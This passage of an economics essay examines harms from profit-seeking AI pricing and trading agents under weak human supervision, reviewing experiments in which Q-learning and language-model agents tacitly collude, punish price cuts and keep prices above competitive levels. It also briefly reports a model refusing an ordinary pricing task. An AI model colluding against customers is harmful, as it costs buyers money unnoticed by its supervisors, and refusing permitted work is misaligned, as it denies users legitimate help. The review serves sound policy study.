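# Externalities from Profit-Seeking AI Agents in Markets with Nominal Human Supervision

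## Market agents and the costs they impose on others

A market agent is software that sets prices, trades or buys for a firm and chooses its own actions within its instructions. The goal is usually profit, through a better margin on a product line, a good average price for a block of shares, or cheaper supplies. A person at the firm can normally check the agent's decisions or switch it off. An agent can do exactly what its firm wants and still leave other people worse off, such as shoppers who pay more or investors who have to sell into a falling market. Economists call such costs externalities and have studied them for about a century.

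### What the agents do and who answers for them

The best-known pricing example involves simple programs rather than AI. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers each used a program to reprice the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, once a day. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the cheaper one, possibly because that seller owned no copy and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in. Together, the two rules raised the price by 26.59% a day, doubling it about every three days. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts that it reached $23,698,655.93. Eventually one seller noticed and turned its program off, but the other seller's program kept running and soon priced the book at 1.270589 times the new price.

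Trading agents often execute orders rather than pick shares. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares at once will push down the price it receives, so it gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits the block into small orders and spreads them over the day to get close to the day's average price. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, describes a version in which AI models forecast prices and volumes while ordinary code splits and times the orders.

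A procurement agent buys things for a person or business. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to "refill my fridge", and the agent places the order. A restaurant chain's agent would monitor stock, ask suppliers for quotes, negotiate and place orders.

A few parties share responsibility for each of these agents. The *deployer* is the firm that uses the agent and takes the profit. The *developer* builds the agent or the model behind it. The *supervisor* is the person at the deployer who has the formal power to check, correct or stop the agent. A small bookseller may be both deployer and supervisor. In a bank the roles are separate, and the developer is often another company whose product the bank cannot inspect. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the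 conduct of British financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Regulators look first to the deployer. According to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*, the US brokerage regulator FINRA holds that firms remain responsible for supervising what their AI does, however autonomous it is. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Developers whose agents arrange loans, payments or investments for consumers could also come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic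 AI* (2026). These approaches assume that the supervisor is able to supervise. Supervision is only nominal when the supervisor has the formal power but lacks the information, time, skill or incentive to use it.

### Fixed rules, trial and error, language models

The booksellers' programs applied fixed formulas written by people. Anyone who read a program's formula could predict its output for a given input, but each program's input was the other's output, and neither seller had the other's formula.

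The second design learns by trial and error. The programmer supplies a goal (profit) and a learning method, and the software chooses the prices. The agent tries a price, records what it earned, and gradually moves toward prices that have earned more. In *Q-learning*, which is common in pricing research, the agent keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action in each situation, including profit the action is likely to lead to later.

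Such learning can be very slow. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which two sellers of an identical product used standard learning methods. Methods that learned only from their own profits typically needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds of pricing to settle near cost. Even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, or about ten weeks at one a minute. Some methods also used the rival's price to work out what each of the seller's other possible prices would have earned, and when both sellers used such methods, they settled within 10,000 rounds. A shop that changes prices daily would therefore have to train one of the slower methods in a simulation before using it to set real prices.

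A language-model agent needs no such training. The deployer writes a prompt that states the goal in ordinary language and includes market data, often with the agent's own notes from earlier rounds, and the model returns a decision. Nobody has to specify a payoff formula, and the agent can adjust within a few rounds because it can put a guess about its rival into words and act on it.

Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently, because the deployer also chooses what information the model receives and how often it makes decisions. Bichler and colleagues tested one set-up in which the model read the raw record of the last 100 rounds and set a new price every round. Querying the model for every price is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper set-up. Every 25 rounds, the model read a summary of how each price had performed and assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices,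 and ordinary software then drew prices using those probabilities. Prices were high when agents of the first kind competed with each other, and close to cost when agents of the second kind did.

Real systems mix the designs. In trading, the FMSB review found that AI mostly serves as a module inside a larger rule-based program, where it makes forecasts or recommends a trading venue.

### How far firms use them in late 2026

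Rule-based automation is common in trading, but autonomous AI is not. Many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to the FMSB, and many order routers that use AI analytics to choose a venue were running at scale before the recent advances in AI. However, the review's practitioners knew of no generative AI (the family that includes language models) used directly in trading, and they said that market-facing AI still works under human supervision.

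Breeden similarly concluded in June 2026 that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research. However, she cites the FMSB review for this, so the two count as one piece of evidence, and it comes from an industry body whose members run these systems.

The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA gives firmer numbers. Of 196 firms, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported. Among those 105:

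| What the firm reports | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Has AI agents at work | 80% |
| Agents act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents have broad autonomy | 2% |
| Uses agents for executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, or plans to within a year | at most 9% |

The 2% figure is reassuring, but the 46% figure is less so, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may not need anyone to approve each action. The booksellers' programs would have fitted that description. The firms also reported on themselves, and the regulators presented the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

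Other reports from the same months also suggest that large institutions limit AI's autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) describes another survey, in which nearly half of the capital-markets firms had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. Human traders said much the same in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), although they have an obvious interest in the answer.

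Some counts look far higher. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is 58% of all firms, against 2% in the British survey. A global survey in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found about 21% of firms past the pilot stage. The surveys most likely count different things. If "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, 58% and 46% are not far apart. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue more generally in *An agentic bank?* that claims of adoption deserve caution while nobody has a clear definition.

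Some parts of the market are adopting agents faster than others, so definitions do not explain everything. Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that major US banks have begun to give agents work in trading, treasury and wealth management. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live retail client accounts in the first half of 2026, and the broker eToro has let investors delegate trades to their own agents since March. A trading desk at Goldman Sachs can therefore be cautious while agents trade for thousands of small accounts.

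There is less evidence on shops. Breeden reports that consumers and merchants have so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with a human completing the purchase. In France, agents that carry out the purchase were not yet on the market when the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, issued its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. Bichler and colleagues note that vendors of AI software offer designs in which a merchant's agent prepares a price change and a human operator approves it. Approval is therefore a standard option, but good figures are lacking on how many merchants keep the approval step and how many operators read what they approve.

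Different agents will often run on the same model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence.

### Externalities, real and pecuniary

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision and is not reflected in the price. Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that burn the woods beside the track. Suppose a train earns the railway 50 and burns 70 worth of timber. The railway runs the train because it does not pay for the timber. Pigou's remedy was a charge equal to the damage. A charge of 70 makes the railway *internalise* the cost, meaning that it bears the cost and so takes it into account, and it no longer runs the train.

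Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that this overlooks the possibility of a deal between the railway and the woodland owner. If the law lets the railway throw sparks, the owner can offer it 60 to cancel the train, which leaves both better off. If the law protects the woods, the railway would have to pay at least 70 for permission to run a train worth only 50. The train stops either way, and the law determines only whether the owner has to pay to stop it. Coase knew that this depends on bargaining being easy. If the track ran past a thousand smallholders, each with one scorched tree, no deal would happen, and the legal rule would decide whether the train runs. Pricing agents are mostly in this second situation, because they deal with crowds of customers who do not know each other.

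Burnt timber is a *real* externality because the damage reaches the owner directly. Effects that reach people only through prices are called *pecuniary*, a distinction usually credited to Jacob Viner in 1931. Without it, almost every purchase would count as an injury to somebody. When a large employer moves to a town, for example, rents rise, and on existing leases landlords gain exactly what tenants lose. In a competitive market that works well, pecuniary effects are transfers like this one, so they don't justify Pigou's charge.

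Pecuniary effects waste resources in some circumstances, two of which matter for market agents. One is market power, which lets a seller hold the price above cost. The higher price drives away buyers who would have paid what the product costs to make. The other is forced selling, which happens when a price fall obliges traders who have borrowed to sell. Their sales push the price down further, and assets go cheaply to whoever has cash. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that pecuniary effects usually cause some waste wherever information is imperfect or people cannot insure against every risk.

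Forced selling is part of why central banks are interested in agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity (the ease of selling without moving the price). The committee also considered the case where many agents respond to similar information. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, describes the same change more generally as a shift in risk from harm inside one firm toward harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

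### One market worked in full

Suppose a product costs 20 a unit to make and demand is Q = 100 − P, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each customer wants one unit. The keenest would pay almost 100, the next 99, and so on down. A customer's surplus is what the unit is worth to them minus the price they pay.

If two or more sellers offer identical units, the competitive price is 20. At this price, no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round of competition. Anyone who charges more loses every sale to a rival who charges slightly less. Eighty customers buy, and their surpluses range from 80 down to 0, for a total of ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. The sellers make no profit.

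If the sellers act as one, their joint profit is (P − 20)(100 − P), which is largest at P = 60. Forty customers then buy, and their surplus is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. Profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

Customers have lost 2,400. Of this, 1,600 went to the sellers, because the forty customers who still buy pay 40 more each. The forty who dropped out lost the other 800, which nobody receives. Their units were worth between 20 and 60 to them and would have cost 20 to make, so each of them loses 20 on average.

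| Price | Units sold | Customers' surplus | Profit | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,450 | 700 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |

For a mark-up of *m* over cost, the transfer is *m*(80 − *m*) and the waste is *m*²/2, so doubling the mark-up quadruples the waste. As the middle row shows, an agent that raises prices modestly mostly moves money from customers to its deployer and creates little waste. Whether this transfer is a serious harm depends on how much one cares who has the money.

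The arithmetic is the same however the price reached 60. The sellers may have secretly agreed on it, or their agents may have arrived at *tacit collusion*, in which prices stay high without any agreement because each firm expects rivals to punish a price cut. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*, whatever its cause.

How much welfare high prices destroy depends on the shape of demand. In the identical-product market that Bichler and colleagues simulated, every customer would pay up to 0.36 for something that cost 0.10, so high prices drove nobody away and only transferred money from customers to sellers. Customers kept 95% of the surplus when the agents worked from summaries at intervals, and 15% when the agents repriced every round from raw histories. In a second market, where products differed and customers could walk away, agents that repriced every round destroyed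 12.9% of the welfare available at the competitive price. Working from summaries at intervals cut the loss to 0.8%. The comparable loss in the Q = 100 − P market is 800 out of 3,200, or 25%, but that is for a perfect cartel.

Textbooks usually class this as market power and keep "externality" for harms such as sparks from a railway. But here too the decision-maker ignores a cost to others, since an agent that maximises profit counts the sellers' gain of 1,600 and leaves out the customers' loss of 2,400. Coase's deal is also possible in theory. Customers could pay the sellers 2,000 to charge 20, and both sides would be 400 better off. A Pigouvian tax of 20 on each unit, however, would raise the cartel's best price from 60 to 70 and drive out ten more customers. Such a tax suits Pigou's railway, which ran too many trains, but the cartel already sells too little. A charge that makes the sellers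 internalise this cost has to rise with the mark-up.

### Hard cases

*An agent that beats rivals by being cheaper.* Suppose a single firm has the Q = 100 − P market to itself and charges 60. A newcomer with the same costs deploys an agent that charges 50 and takes every sale. The old firm loses 1,600, the newcomer earns 30 × 50 = 1,500, and customers gain 450. The net gain is 350, even though the old firm had no part in the decision and lost more than the newcomer earned. The law should leave this pecuniary effect alone. If the newcomer had to compensate its rival, it would owe 1,600 out of a profit of 1,500, so it would stay out of the market and customers would keep paying 60.

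Simulations by Bichler and colleagues produced a similar result. A language-model agent that undercut slower learning programs earned 72–74% of the industry's profit in the final tenth of the rounds, while customers kept most of the surplus. The harm to its rivals alone is no reason to object, but there would be a reason if the agent were pricing below cost to drive them out and raise prices afterwards.

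Suppose a buying agent bargains badly for its user and pays 110 for supplies it could have bought for 100. The extra 10 goes to the supplier, and the loss falls on the firm that chose the agent. Economists call that firm the principal, meaning the party the agent acts for. There is no externality, because the firm bears the cost itself and has good reason to find a better agent or raise the problem with the developer. But if so many agents overpay that the supplier raises its list price for everyone, other buyers also pay more because of a choice they did not make.

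On August 1, 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a server. The system failed to record completed orders as completed and kept sending them, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes, as Chiodo and Müller describe. The externality was the disturbance to other people's trades during the malfunction, which is harder to measure and probably much smaller than the loss Knight bore as the deployer.

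If a pricing agent overcharges each of a thousand customers by 3 pence a day, together they lose £10,950 a year. The harm to outsiders is as real as if one customer had lost the whole sum, but that customer would hire a lawyer. Someone who loses £10.95 over a year will not spend an hour on it, and most would never find out, since receipts don't show the price they would otherwise have paid. Even a customer who did notice would be doing unpaid work for the other 999, because a successful complaint lowers the price for everyone. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) develops a general theory of this problem, in which small groups with a lot at stake organise but large groups whose members each have little at stake mostly do not.

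The deployer, meanwhile, collects the £30 in one place and can see it in the daily figures. Customers' silence is therefore weak evidence that an agent is harmless, and a supervisor who waits for complaints may never receive any. In the Q = 100 − P market, the forty people who stopped buying are the least visible victims. They bear all of the 800 that nobody receives and have no purchase to complain about.

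## Collusion by pricing algorithms that learn

In the Q = 100 − P market, two sellers who both charge 60 earn 800 each. Either could charge 59 and take nearly all of the 1,600. Prices stay high only if something keeps both sellers from undercutting. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, but learning agents can also keep prices high in other ways, and a rule that stops one of these may not stop the others.

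### Collusion as a strategy and as an outcome

Many economists define collusion by the strategies firms use. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when they use rewards and punishments to keep prices above the competitive level. A high price is collusive under this definition only if rivals would respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

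Other researchers define collusion by its outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive price. The argument for this usage is that high prices hurt customers whatever strategy produced them.

The two definitions can give different results for the same market. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning agents that chose how much to produce. The agents held output below the competitive level, which raised prices, so by outcome they colluded. But as Calvano and colleagues point out, the agents cut output even further when they had no memory and cared only about the current round. Agents with no memory cannot punish anyone, so these agents had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy. Conversely, two firms that punish every price cut below 30 collude by strategy, though they waste only 50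 in the Q = 100 − P market.

The strategy behind high prices affects both how the problem is likely to develop and how to remedy it. In an earlier version of their paper, Calvano and colleagues note that better technology should reduce the problem if prices are high because agents are not smart enough, but will make it worse if the agents are already "too smart".

### When undercutting does not pay

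Let C be a firm's profit per round in the cartel, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit in every later round, once the rival has begun to punish. The discount factor δ is how much the firm values a pound of profit next round, compared with a pound now. Staying in the cartel is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

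δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

In the Q = 100 − P market, C is 800, D is almost 1,600, and N is 0 if the rival punishes by pricing at cost forever. The threshold is therefore 800/1,600, or 1/2. With four firms, each earns 400 in the cartel, and the threshold rises to 1,200/1,600, or 3/4. At 5% annual interest, sellers who reprice daily have a discount factor of about 0.9999, well above both thresholds.

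Temporary punishment can also work. If the rival prices at cost for two rounds and then returns to 60, the two firms can sustain that price whenever δ is at least 0.62. One round of punishment is never enough here, because the deviator gains 800 now and loses 800 later, a loss it discounts.

The condition shows which prices firms can sustain, but it doesn't predict which price they will reach. Any shared price between 20 and 60 has the same threshold of 1/2, because undercutting always doubles the deviator's profit for one round. Charging 20 forever is also stable. Two human sellers who are not allowed to talk to each other have to find one of these arrangements by guesswork, which is why competition authorities have been fairly relaxed about tacit collusion. Experiments can test whether software finds one more easily.

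### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning agent keeps its running estimates in a table, with one row for each situation (here, the two prices charged last round) and one column for each price it could charge now. Each entry counts later profit at a discount and assumes that the agent will choose well afterwards. The agent finds the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest entry. Occasionally it picks a price at random, because it can only learn about prices it tries. It then collects its profit, sees what the rival charged, and revises the one entry it used:

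new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15, and both agents in the Q = 100 − P market have been charging 60. Continuing to charge 60 is worth 800/0.05 = 16,000 to each. One agent's entry for cutting to 59 is 16,500, so it cuts and earns 1,599. The best entry in the next row is only 14,000, because earlier cuts led to two or three poor rounds before prices recovered. The new estimate of the value of cutting is therefore 1,599 + 0.95 × 14,000 = 14,899, which lowers the entry for 59 to 16,260. A second cut to 59 lowers it to 16,056, and a third to 15,882. This is less than 16,000, so the agent returns to 60 and stays there.

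In this procedure, the agent treats the other firm's prices as part of its environment. No step refers to a rival or an agreement.

### What two Q-learning agents did

Calvano and colleagues put two such agents in a simulated market where products differ slightly and customers can buy from neither firm. A unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's share of customers at prices p₁ and p₂ is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

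and firm 2's share has the same form. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. The competitive price works out at about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit at about 1.92. About 6% of customers buy nothing at the first price and about 27% at the second.

Each agent chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its choice depended only on the two agents' prices in the last round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 table entries. The discount factor was 0.95, well above the threshold of about 0.40 at which the threat of permanent punishment can sustain collusion in this market. Both agents began by choosing at random and gradually experimented less. A session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000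 sessions for each setting.

The researchers measured the result as *profit gain*, which is (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit). It is 0% under competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the combination they studied most closely.

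The researchers tested whether punishment kept prices high by letting the agents finish learning and then forcing one to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in the next round, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. When the forced cut was small, both agents cut further in the next round, which an attempt to regain lost customers would not explain.

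In the controls, agents without memory earned little more than competitive profits, and so did short-sighted agents. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which the coarse price grid alone could explain about 12%. This is the reverse of Waltman and Kaymak's result, and it is also good evidence that these agents colluded in Harrington's sense.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the forced price cut with Q-learning agents in the same market. The rival cut its price by 1.3 units for each unit of the deviator's cut. A firm maximising only its current profit would have cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 units.

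Calvano and colleagues also varied the market:

| Change to the experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical firms) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A competitor enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Random entry did the most damage to the enforcement itself. Punishments became mild, and undercutting paid in a sizeable share of cases.

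A supervisor who looked inside one of these agents would find 3,375 numbers, but no message to a rival and no instruction to keep prices high. The supervisor could expose the punishment by forcing an agent to cut its price, but would have to think of trying this.

### Agents that price at different speeds

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that prices can rise without any punishment if one firm reprices faster than the other. In the paper's example, costs are zero and each firm sells 1 − (own price) + (rival's price). If the firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

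Now suppose firm B can react instantly, while firm A can change its price only once a week. Whatever A charges, B's most profitable reply is (1 + A's price)/2. A knows that a price cut will win few customers, because B will cut its price too within moments. Once A takes B's reply into account, its best price is 1.50, and B replies with 1.25. A earns 1.125 and B earns 1.5625. B does what is most profitable at every moment, so neither firm is punishing the other.

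Both firms earn more than they would at equal speed, so the slower one has little reason to catch up. When B is only twice as fast, A earns 8% more than at equal speed.

Brown and MacKay also collected prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers in 2018 and 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one did so daily, and two did so weekly. The weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more than the fastest one for identical products. The fast retailers also changed their prices more often in the three days after a weekly retailer changed its prices. These patterns fit the model, but the weekly retailers may also have charged more because their customers were less price-sensitive. When Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data, they estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Unlike the observed price gaps,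 these estimates depend on the model being right.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), by the same economists, adds commitment, so the fast firm sticks to its pricing rule for a long time. The rival cares only about current profit and so could never take part in a normal cartel. In their example, the competitive price is 1 and the full cartel price is 2. The fast firm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise charges whatever is most profitable against the rival's price. The rival complies because it earns 0.76, as much as it could get by deviating. The fast firm earns 1.21, more than the 1 it would earn in a full cartel. The rule contains a threat, but one firm can make it alone, and customers may end up worse off than under a cartel of both firms.

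### High prices from a fixed mix

A firm's commitment to a pricing strategy can also raise prices without any threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where one firm uses a *no-regret* learner, an agent whose average profit ends up at least as high as the best single price would have earned over the same period. The other firm picks its prices at random with fixed probabilities and ignores its rival. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes this line of research for general readers.

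Suppose a product costs nothing to make, one buyer a day will pay up to £1.00 for it, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The fixed firm charges £1.00 on 52% of days and 50p on the rest, in random order. If the learner charges 99p, it sells on 52% of days and averages 51p a day. If it charges 49p, it sells every day but averages only 49p, so it settles on 99p. The fixed firm sells at 50p on the other 48% of days and averages 24p. The buyer pays about 75p on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

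The fixed firm does better by leaving the learner enough business at the high price. If it charged 98p every day to take all the sales, the learner would soon price below 98p, and the two would keep undercutting each other towards zero. The fixed firm cannot threaten anyone, because its prices do not respond to anything.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, for some no-regret learners, a rival can draw its prices from a fixed mix that leaves neither firm with a reason to change its algorithm. Their proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in their numerical work prices are about 74% of it or more. The result covers only two-seller models with fixed total demand, and nobody has yet shown that real sellers price this way.

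### Errors in learning

Some agents charge high prices by mistake. Suppose an agent would earn more at a price of 55 than at a price of 60, but demand is weak the first few times it tries 55. Its profit estimate for 55 falls below its estimate for 60, and it switches to 60. If it updates only the estimate for the price it is charging and has nearly stopped experimenting, it may never discover that 55 is more profitable. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the agent keeps charging the overrated price and lowers its estimate as the results come in.

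Bad luck in testing prices could lead algorithms to abandon high prices as easily as low ones, but it pushes prices up when rivals' tests coincide. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe work by Hansen and colleagues (2021) in which two identical agents with no randomness always try the same price at the same moment. Neither ever sees what it would earn by undercutting the other, so both conclude that low prices earn less. A related error, which Calvano and colleagues call "collusion by mistake", can arise when a firm's software ignores competitors while estimating demand and so underestimates how many customers a lower price would attract.

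Q-learning agents in general might therefore only appear to collude. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply that this depends on how the agents explore. They argue that agents do learn genuine punishment if they experiment at random, even if they update only their estimate for the price they tried.

### Objections to the experiments

One objection is that these agents learn slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed 850,000 rounds, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes, though profits began to rise well before the end. Training in a simulation only partly helps, because punishment depends on the partner. When the researchers paired trained agents with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. For a shop, that could still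 be most of a year. I think the objection mostly holds for simple Q-learning in retail. It is much weaker in markets with thousands of trades an hour, or for agents that learn faster.

The experiments also mostly pair agents of the same design, which may make coordination easier. Unequal costs reduced the profit gain only modestly, but Calvano and colleagues accept that they need to test different kinds of algorithm against each other. This objection doesn't apply to Brown and MacKay's models or the fixed mix, where prices are high because the firms use different technology.

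A third worry is that the results depend on the settings. The published range of 70–90% comes from settings the researchers thought sensible. The earlier version of the paper, which tested a wider range of settings in a somewhat different market, reported 40% to 99%. Profits were lowest when agents explored widely and forgot quickly. But deployers choose the settings, and a deployer that tunes its agent for profit will tend to drop settings that lead to competition.

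In experiments, many learning methods do reach the competitive price. When Bichler and colleagues paired standard methods in a market with identical products, prices ended near cost in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, although two copies of UCB kept prices near the ceiling. Identical products do not fully explain this result, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents still had a profit gain above 77% in such a market. The choice of method matters a great deal, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The experiments therefore establish that ordinary learning software can collude without being instructed to, but they are weak evidence about how often it does.

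### A remedy for each cause

If pricing algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts, an authority has to detect the punishment. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies demand a copy of the pricing software and test it in a simulation of the industry, which would be impossible with a human manager. The obvious test would be to force a price cut and see whether the other algorithms retaliate.

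That test would clear the firms in Brown and MacKay's first model, where the fast firm only does what is best for itself. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms*, argue that antitrust law cannot address this kind of pricing and that regulators should instead control when and how firms set prices. Making all firms reprice at the same moments would restore competition in the simple model. If both firms also committed to formulas based on each other's prices, a regulator would have to restrict the formulas as well, because Brown and MacKay show that such formulas can support high prices even when both firms reprice equally fast. An online marketplace could impose either rule on its sellers, but if it earns more when they do, it would have reason to let some of them reprice faster.

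A ban on threats would also not catch the fixed mix of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss proposals to check each firm's prices for *swap regret*. A firm has swap regret if it would have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. In the 50p example, the firm using the fixed mix fails the check because it sold nothing on the days it charged £1.00, when 98p would have won every sale. Average prices have to be competitive if both firms pass, but the learner can pass alone while the buyer still pays 75p.

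When high prices result from learning errors, the deployer can correct them by letting its agent experiment for longer or by switching to one of the faster methods that also evaluate untried prices. It has a reason to do so, because its rival will not punish a price cut and the first firm to correct its agent will take customers from the other. An attentive supervisor would therefore tend to bring these prices down. Under enforced collusion, the same supervisor would try a lower price, see profits fall, and restore the old price.

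## Collusion by language-model agents

Slow learning is a good reason to doubt that Q-learning agents would collude in an ordinary shop, but it applies much less to language-model agents, which start with general knowledge about pricing from their training text. In experiments, pairs of them reach high prices within 300 rounds. It is harder to tell whether they collude in Harrington's sense, with rivals punishing price cuts, because most experiments record only prices and not how rivals would respond to a cut.

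### One round of a pricing agent

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built a pricing agent that several later experiments copy. At the start of each round, ordinary software assembles a prompt that gives the goal of maximising the user's long-run profit, the cost of a unit and a price above which nobody would buy. The prompt also contains a record of both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 rounds, and two short files of plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. The software charges that price, calculates the sales and adds the results to the record.

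The files matter because a language model retains no information between calls. An agent without competitors found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped both files after every round.

In one example from the paper, the agent opened at a price of 1.50 against a rival at 3.75. In round 4 it charged 1.75 against 2.50 and earned 52.90. The rival then gradually lowered its price, and by round 9 both charged 1.80 and earned 32.66 each. At the competitive price of 1.47, each would have earned about 22. By then the agent had noted that it did best when it priced slightly below its rival, but that very low prices would hurt its profit.

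The prompts did not mention collusion or punishment, reveal the demand formula, or say that the rival was a machine. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

### How much the wording matters

Fish and colleagues used the same two-firm market as the Q-learning experiments, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs, in one case because it might "take advantage of consumers".

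They compared two versions of the opening instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. The profit prompt repeated the instruction to do nothing that would undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged riskier experiments and included the statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the agents earned 55% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. With the profit prompt, prices were higher and profits were close to the monopoly level. Some of those agents charged more than a monopolist would. The agents with the profit prompt understood demand without the reminder about undercutting. When asked whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

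Prices also stayed high under random demand and unequal product quality. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model about two years newer. The average price was 1.79, and the agents earned 43% of the extra profit a cartel would earn. This was less than GPT-4 earned with the same prompt, but the tendency toward high prices remained.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence the price, but these shifts are small, since even agents given the undercutting prompt priced 0.22 above the competitive level. Worry about price wars is probably only part of the reason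 prices stayed high.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied how differences between sellers affect collusion. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the researchers varied how far ahead each agent should look and how much it saw of its competitors' past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
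|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
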